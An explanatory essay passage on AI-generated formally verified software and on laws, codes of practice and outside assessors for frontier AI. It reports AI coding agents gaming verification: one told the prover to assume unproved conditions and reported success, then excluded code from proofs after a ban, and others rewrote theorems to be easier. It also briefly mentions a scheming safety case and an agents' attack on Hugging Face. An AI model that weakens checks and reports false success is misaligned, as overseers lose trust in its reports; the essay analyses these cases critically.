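Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds a patient's highest heart rate in a list of readings, such as 72, 95 and 88.

| Specification | A program that meets it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is at least 0 | Always returns 0 | 0 |
| The answer is at least as large as every reading | Adds up the readings | 255 |
| The answer is also one of the readings | Returns the largest reading | 95 |

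The first row follows an example in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). A proof checker would accept all three programs. The third looks right until a sensor falls off and the monitor records 999 to signal an error. The program then returns 999 and still meets its specification. Somebody who knows the monitor has to add a rule about error codes to prevent this.

Such mistakes also happen in real projects. One of secunet's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and put two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The connection seemed to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted message with other SSH software. Standard tests showed that another module's code was right for the smallest version of an encryption method but wrong for larger ones.

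Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reproduced another team's method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on one set of exercises, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether they would stop. Vempaty's group also built a tool that ties each program to a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

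Some agents make a proof easier by weakening what it has to show. When one of secunet's agents could not prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned the trick, but the agent then began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. Yao and colleagues often saw coding agents rewrite a theorem to make it easier to prove. Kleppmann's third step therefore needs an extra safeguard to prevent the AI from changing what has to be proved without anyone noticing.

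A proof also covers only the parts of a system that somebody has modelled. Ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The programmer kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent test it with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it could crash the program with a 156-byte file whose header gave an enormous size, because nobody had proved anything about the code that reads headers. The agent also found a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

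### Proofs for code that changes

Programmers change most software constantly, and *ProofCoder* (2026) notes that a change to the program or its specification can invalidate existing proofs. In the projects Ye and colleagues studied, an agent rewriting one piece of code sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

AI should make repairs cheaper too. *ProofCoder* raised the share of proofs that AI completed from 47 to 60 per cent while halving the computing cost. Agents can also choose code that is easy to prove correct. In a few *Vero* projects, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a slower, simpler one that met the same specifications. A company might accept slower code for a settings page but not for a search engine.

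None of these benchmarks measures the effort of keeping proofs up to date through years of changes. Ye and colleagues list this maintenance as future work. It matters a great deal for adoption, as the laborious changes to seL4 showed.

### Can AI write the specification?

Kleppmann hoped that AI would help here as well, by translating between ordinary and formal language. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real requests to fix or improve existing software. A typical request was a complaint that part of a chart was cut off. Claude Opus 4.8 had to change the code, and hidden tests checked the result.

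The model passed the tests 85.0 per cent of the time when working from the request alone and 95.1 per cent of the time with a correct formal specification. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which code to change, but most of it remained after controlling for this. When the model had to write its own specification first, it passed 84.8 per cent of the time, no better than with the request alone.

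AI auditors accepted only 56 per cent of the model's specifications. The rejected ones were usually right about the functions they covered but left out others that the request also affected. The mistake is natural, because the person who complained about the chart did not list those functions either.

Writing a specification is probably still easier than writing a proof by hand, as Kleppmann claimed. But AI has reduced the work of proving so much that the specification now takes up a larger share of the remaining effort. Writing the specification also requires someone who understands both what users want and how to express it mathematically.

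### Specifications in English

Many programmers who work with AI agents now write a specification before any code. In February 2026, three engineers at the security software company StrongDM described a "Software Factory" in which agents write, test and release the code. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people design the specifications and choose test scenarios, but nobody reviews the code.

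This sounds like the old ideal of complete specification, but the engineers judge the result by test scores rather than proof. These specifications are usually written in ordinary language, and some follow a template such as EARS, which has standard sentence patterns like "When the user presses Save, the system shall store the file." A template makes requirements clearer, but somebody must still translate the requirements into mathematics before a proof checker can use them.

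Ma and colleagues also gave their model correct specifications in the EARS format. Its code then passed the hidden tests 97.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with formal specifications. But when AI auditors looked for inputs on which the code behaved wrongly, only 80.0 per cent of the results survived. With formal specifications, 94.2 per cent passed both the tests and a proof. The researchers checked the two groups in different ways, which may explain some of this gap.

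English specifications are the lighter method, because a programmer can write one in an afternoon, hand it to an agent and correct it after seeing the result. StrongDM's practice therefore meets, without formal proof, the need in Kleppmann's fourth step to check code that nobody reads.

### Who uses proof routinely?

The clearest examples come from large companies and from software with stable requirements. According to clawdbytes (2026), which summarises an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides who may access what. Microsoft is using it to verify an encryption library. Secunet's encryption modules are similar, because published standards define exactly what they must compute. These examples fit the prediction that proof will be used mainly for components with stable specifications.

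According to the same summary, more than 8,000 public GitHub repositories contain Lean code. GitHub hosts several hundred million repositories, and much of the Lean code is mathematics. The 2020 surveys of formal-methods experts don't help answer this question because they were done before AI could write proofs.

De Moura (2026) reported in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI was writing 25 to 30 per cent of new code at Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. "No one is formally verifying the result," he wrote. De Moura wants people to use Lean, which gives him a reason to stress the danger, but also a reason to mention widespread use if he knew of any.

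Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* likewise calls verified systems rare and expensive, and attributes this to incompatible tools. For example, researchers have produced dozens of mathematical descriptions of the programming language C, and a proof based on one often cannot be combined with a proof based on another. Formal verification does have a network effect here, because a shared description would become more useful as more people built proofs on it.

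Kleppmann suspected that the main obstacle would soon be culture, because programmers would take time to realise that proof had become practical. Evidence since then suggests that specifications and unfinished tools are bigger obstacles. But his forecast is only a year old, and most of the results that support it date from the past six months, so companies could hardly have reorganised their work around them yet.

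### What if testing gets cheaper too?

AI also makes the alternatives to proof easier. In *SWE-Proof*, AI auditors searched for inputs on which a code change behaved wrongly, and found many faults without proving anything. The audited model's success rate fell from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent when only changes that survived this search were counted. kirancodes's agent needed about a day to run its 105 million tests.

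Companies therefore have to compare proof with AI-assisted testing, and not with the testing they did in 2020. Suppose a company has already tested a piece of software and is deciding whether to prove it correct as well. The proof is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss from the bugs that only a proof would prevent:

| Situation | Cost of proof | Expected loss from those bugs | Worth proving? |
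|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
| AI writes the proof | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| AI also improves the tests | $2,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Attackers use AI to find bugs | $2,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

These figures are invented, but they show why a fiftyfold fall in the cost of proof might not be enough. Secunet's experience suggests that testing and proof are partly complementary. Tests caught mistakes and gaps in the specifications the AI agents had written, while proof ruled out classes of crashes that no finite set of tests could exclude.

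The last row may matter most, because an attacker with an AI agent can now search overnight for the rare bugs that Hoare thought companies could leave alone. This gives companies a good reason to prove the code that reads files and messages from strangers, especially since "never read outside the program's own memory" is a short specification that rarely changes. A program that formats internal sales reports has few attackers and new requirements every month, so its owners will probably keep testing it instead.

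## Can laws and outside assessors keep rigorous methods in use?

Companies may skip even a cheap safety method if most of the benefit goes to other people. A government can require the method, but such rules often fail. The US Defense Department, for example, tried for 14 years to get its software written in one programming language, Ada, and then gave up.

### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the US Department of Defense's systems used at least 450 programming languages and dialects, according to an estimate in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. The department therefore commissioned a single language, Ada, for weapons and other machines with built-in computers. Ada's compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs. For example, a programmer can declare that one number is a height in feet and another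 a height in metres, and the compiler will refuse to add them.

In 1983 the US Department of Defense required Ada for all new mission-critical applications, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its software. But Ada was hard to compile, and it took several years after the language came out in 1980 for compilers usable on real projects to appear. Even those were slow, unreliable and expensive. Many organisations outside the department tried Ada in the mid-1980s, chose another language and would not reconsider when the tools improved.

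A project that wanted to use another language needed a waiver from a senior official. Officials granted most requests, but they issued only 31 waivers between 1992 and the Council's study. In 1994 Ada accounted for just a third of the mission-critical code written in languages of its general type. Another 22 per cent was in C, which had never been on the department's approved list. Some of that code may have been older than the rule, but the Council concluded that many projects had simply ignored the waiver process. Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would make them look bad, so they used Ada even where it was a poor choice. If every project had applied, the officials would not have had the expertise to judge all the requests.

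The National Research Council still thought Ada produced better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, but admitted the data were too poor to prove this. Its committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products. The council advised the department to keep the requirement for weapons and similar systems and drop it elsewhere. If the department would not spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools, the council advised it to abandon the requirement completely.

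Emmett Paige, the official in charge of the policy, ended the Ada mandate on 29 April 1997 (Hamilton and Pape, *Ada*, 2017). Keller quotes a vice president of Rational, which sold Ada tools, who thought ending the mandate might help Ada because many engineers resented being forced to use it. The department also closed its Ada office, which had supported the training of more than 7,000 military personnel, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998). Ada survived in niche uses, including aircraft and railways.

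### What makes a mandate last?

The Ada and OSI mandates had three weaknesses that the rules for offshore platforms and airliners mostly avoided.

The first was a lack of working products. Officials required Ada and OSI before suppliers could provide good tools, so people who obeyed early had the worst experience. US regulators required FHIR only after hospitals' software suppliers were already using it.

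Second, nobody reliably stopped people who disobeyed. A defence project could use a language other than Ada without getting the required waiver and carry on, whereas a British offshore operator could not legally run a platform until an inspector had accepted its safety case.

Finally, the OSI requirement was easy to avoid. Agencies could obtain a waiver, or buy the software and not use it. Aircraft makers may also depart from their standard, but only if they convince a regulator that their own method is safe enough.

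A mandate can avoid all three weaknesses and still fail if the method works badly, as the Defense Department found with its document-heavy software standard.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case from frontier developers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they write two main safety documents.

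The first is a framework that describes how the developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks, and how much risk it will accept. The second is a report on each model, which the developer gives to the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what circumstances would invalidate the explanation. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had complained that the case lacked the last of these.

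A model report therefore contains most of the parts of a safety case, and under the code, developers should not go ahead if they find the risks unacceptable. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. After release, the European Commission could use its powers under the Act, from August 2026, to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model. A developer may reject the code, as Meta did in 2025, but then has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

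### Standards that missed their deadline

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules depend on technical standards, which turn general duties such as "accuracy" into requirements an engineer can check. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching part of the law.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish these standards by April 2025. A year after that deadline, most were still unfinished, although the rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Framework Newsletter (2026) reported in late April that the European Parliament and the member states' governments broadly agreed on later dates. The rules would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028.

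This would at least avoid the mistake US officials made with Ada, when they enforced a deadline before the tools were ready. But a company that hurried to prepare for 2026 would have spent its money early for little benefit. If companies expect the next deadline to move too, fewer will prepare for it, and the standards bodies will have less reason to hurry.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

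SB 53 sets no limit on risk and does not require a safety case. Its main effect is to make a developer's own promises enforceable. If a developer breaks its published framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test would break the law by releasing one, but it could lawfully remove the promise first. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its affirmative case.

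The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state a reason to challenge even a well-documented release. That December, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was proposing to replace the act with SB 53's wording. The final version has no such prohibition, but it creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

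Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called the strongest of its kind in the United States to date.

The rules in Europe, California and New York avoid the first weakness of the Ada mandate, because developers already know how to write frameworks and test reports. They do less well on the other two:

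| Rule | What developers must produce | Can an official refuse a release in advance? | Easiest way to avoid a demanding safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework, and for each model an argument that the risks are acceptable | No, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal | Accept a high level of risk in the framework |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | A published framework and a report on each new model | No | Promise little, or change the framework |

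### Federal control without a published rule

President Trump's administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

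Officials have nevertheless gained a good deal of control. By July they were deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the administration finished a framework for testing models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

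The OSI mandate was a detailed public rule that nobody enforced. Here, officials may have real power over developers, but the rule they apply is not public. Officials can use that power to delay a dangerous model, but it gives developers no clear reason to produce rigorous evidence, because developers cannot be sure what evidence would satisfy the next official.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

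| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to refuse a release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval first | The government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

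All three would therefore let the government refuse a release, but only the MONITOR Act would normally require approval before an advanced model is released, so the model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. With only a power to block, officials would have to find the problem in time to stop the release.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in other ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would bear a larger share of the harm. It would also let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

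Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as relying on evaluations rather than safety cases. A regulator could still ask for a safety case as part of its standards, and developers would have a much stronger reason to write a good one if a weak one could block a release.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the proposals have quickly become stricter. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte required outside audits but would have overridden some state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

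### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can start work without a finished standard. They can pick one question, look at a company's internal data and publish what they find. This makes outside assessment a lightweight practice, although a single assessment can be very thorough.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

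OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

METR had already shown what an outsider could add when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger of AI automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

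Anthropic's next report, in August, acknowledged early signs of this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that the August report had understated the acceleration.

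Anthropic's estimate compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR's compared recent progress with earlier progress. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 70 per cent of the rise. Without that extra help the pace would have been 1.3, so the help made progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's statement could therefore have been true even though the pace had doubled, but readers of its report might not have realised how much had changed.

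Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it. Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to write an affirmative case, because it had dropped that requirement in February.

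METR's assessment also showed the limits of this kind of access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. Bank examiners also keep much of what they learn confidential, but they work for regulators who can restrict what the bank does. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs Anthropic's permission for access. It also works with OpenAI, so it may overlook the same things at both companies.

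Assessors are more useful when the company has written down its reasoning. In May, METR objected that an argument was missing a step, a gap it could not have found in a table of test scores. Safety cases are supposed to invite this kind of criticism, and a risk report with a persistent outside critic can provide some of it with less work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but had changed his mind because this one disclosed so much that Anthropic could have kept secret.

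### Auditors by the end of the year

More companies are now promising to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Each company would adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

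In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start before there are agreed minimum standards to check against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

An audit of internal controls can also fail to check whether a model is safe. If a company requires two managers to approve each release, an auditor can confirm that two managers signed every form, but the released model may still be dangerous. Haddon-Cave found the same mistake in audits of British military safety cases.

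### Should companies write the standards?

Mueller and Yoo favour voluntary standards and argue that critics should compare them with existing regulation, not with an ideal that no government could achieve. The engineers who know the technology best can help write voluntary standards. Companies can try several at once and keep the ones that work, and the same standard can apply in many countries. Europe's unfinished standards partly support this argument, but CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting them, are also private bodies, so private drafting doesn't guarantee speed.

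Mueller and Yoo point to the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. But many of those were compatibility standards, which spread through a network effect that safety standards mostly lack. Some management standards have spread without a network effect. For example, many companies follow ISO 27001, an information-security standard, because large customers ask for a certificate. Customers could demand something similar from AI developers, but they have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would mostly fall on strangers.

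Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the people with the most expertise often work for the companies that a strict standard would slow down. Those companies might write a standard that describes what they already do, or one that only a company of their size can afford to meet. Either could look rigorous without changing which models they release.

Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public now bears the costs. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

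Lawsuits could make voluntary standards matter more. American courts often treat an industry's normal precautions as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that ignored a widely used standard would have a weaker defense after an accident. But this also gives developers a reason to agree on a low standard, which would be easier to meet and could still help them in court.

An industry committee wrote the aircraft software standard, but regulators decide whether to accept the evidence and certify the aircraft. AI developers could similarly draft a standard for safety cases while a regulator kept the power to block a model's release. No American law currently gives a regulator that power, so a developer can help write the standard, decide whether it has met it, and release the model anyway.
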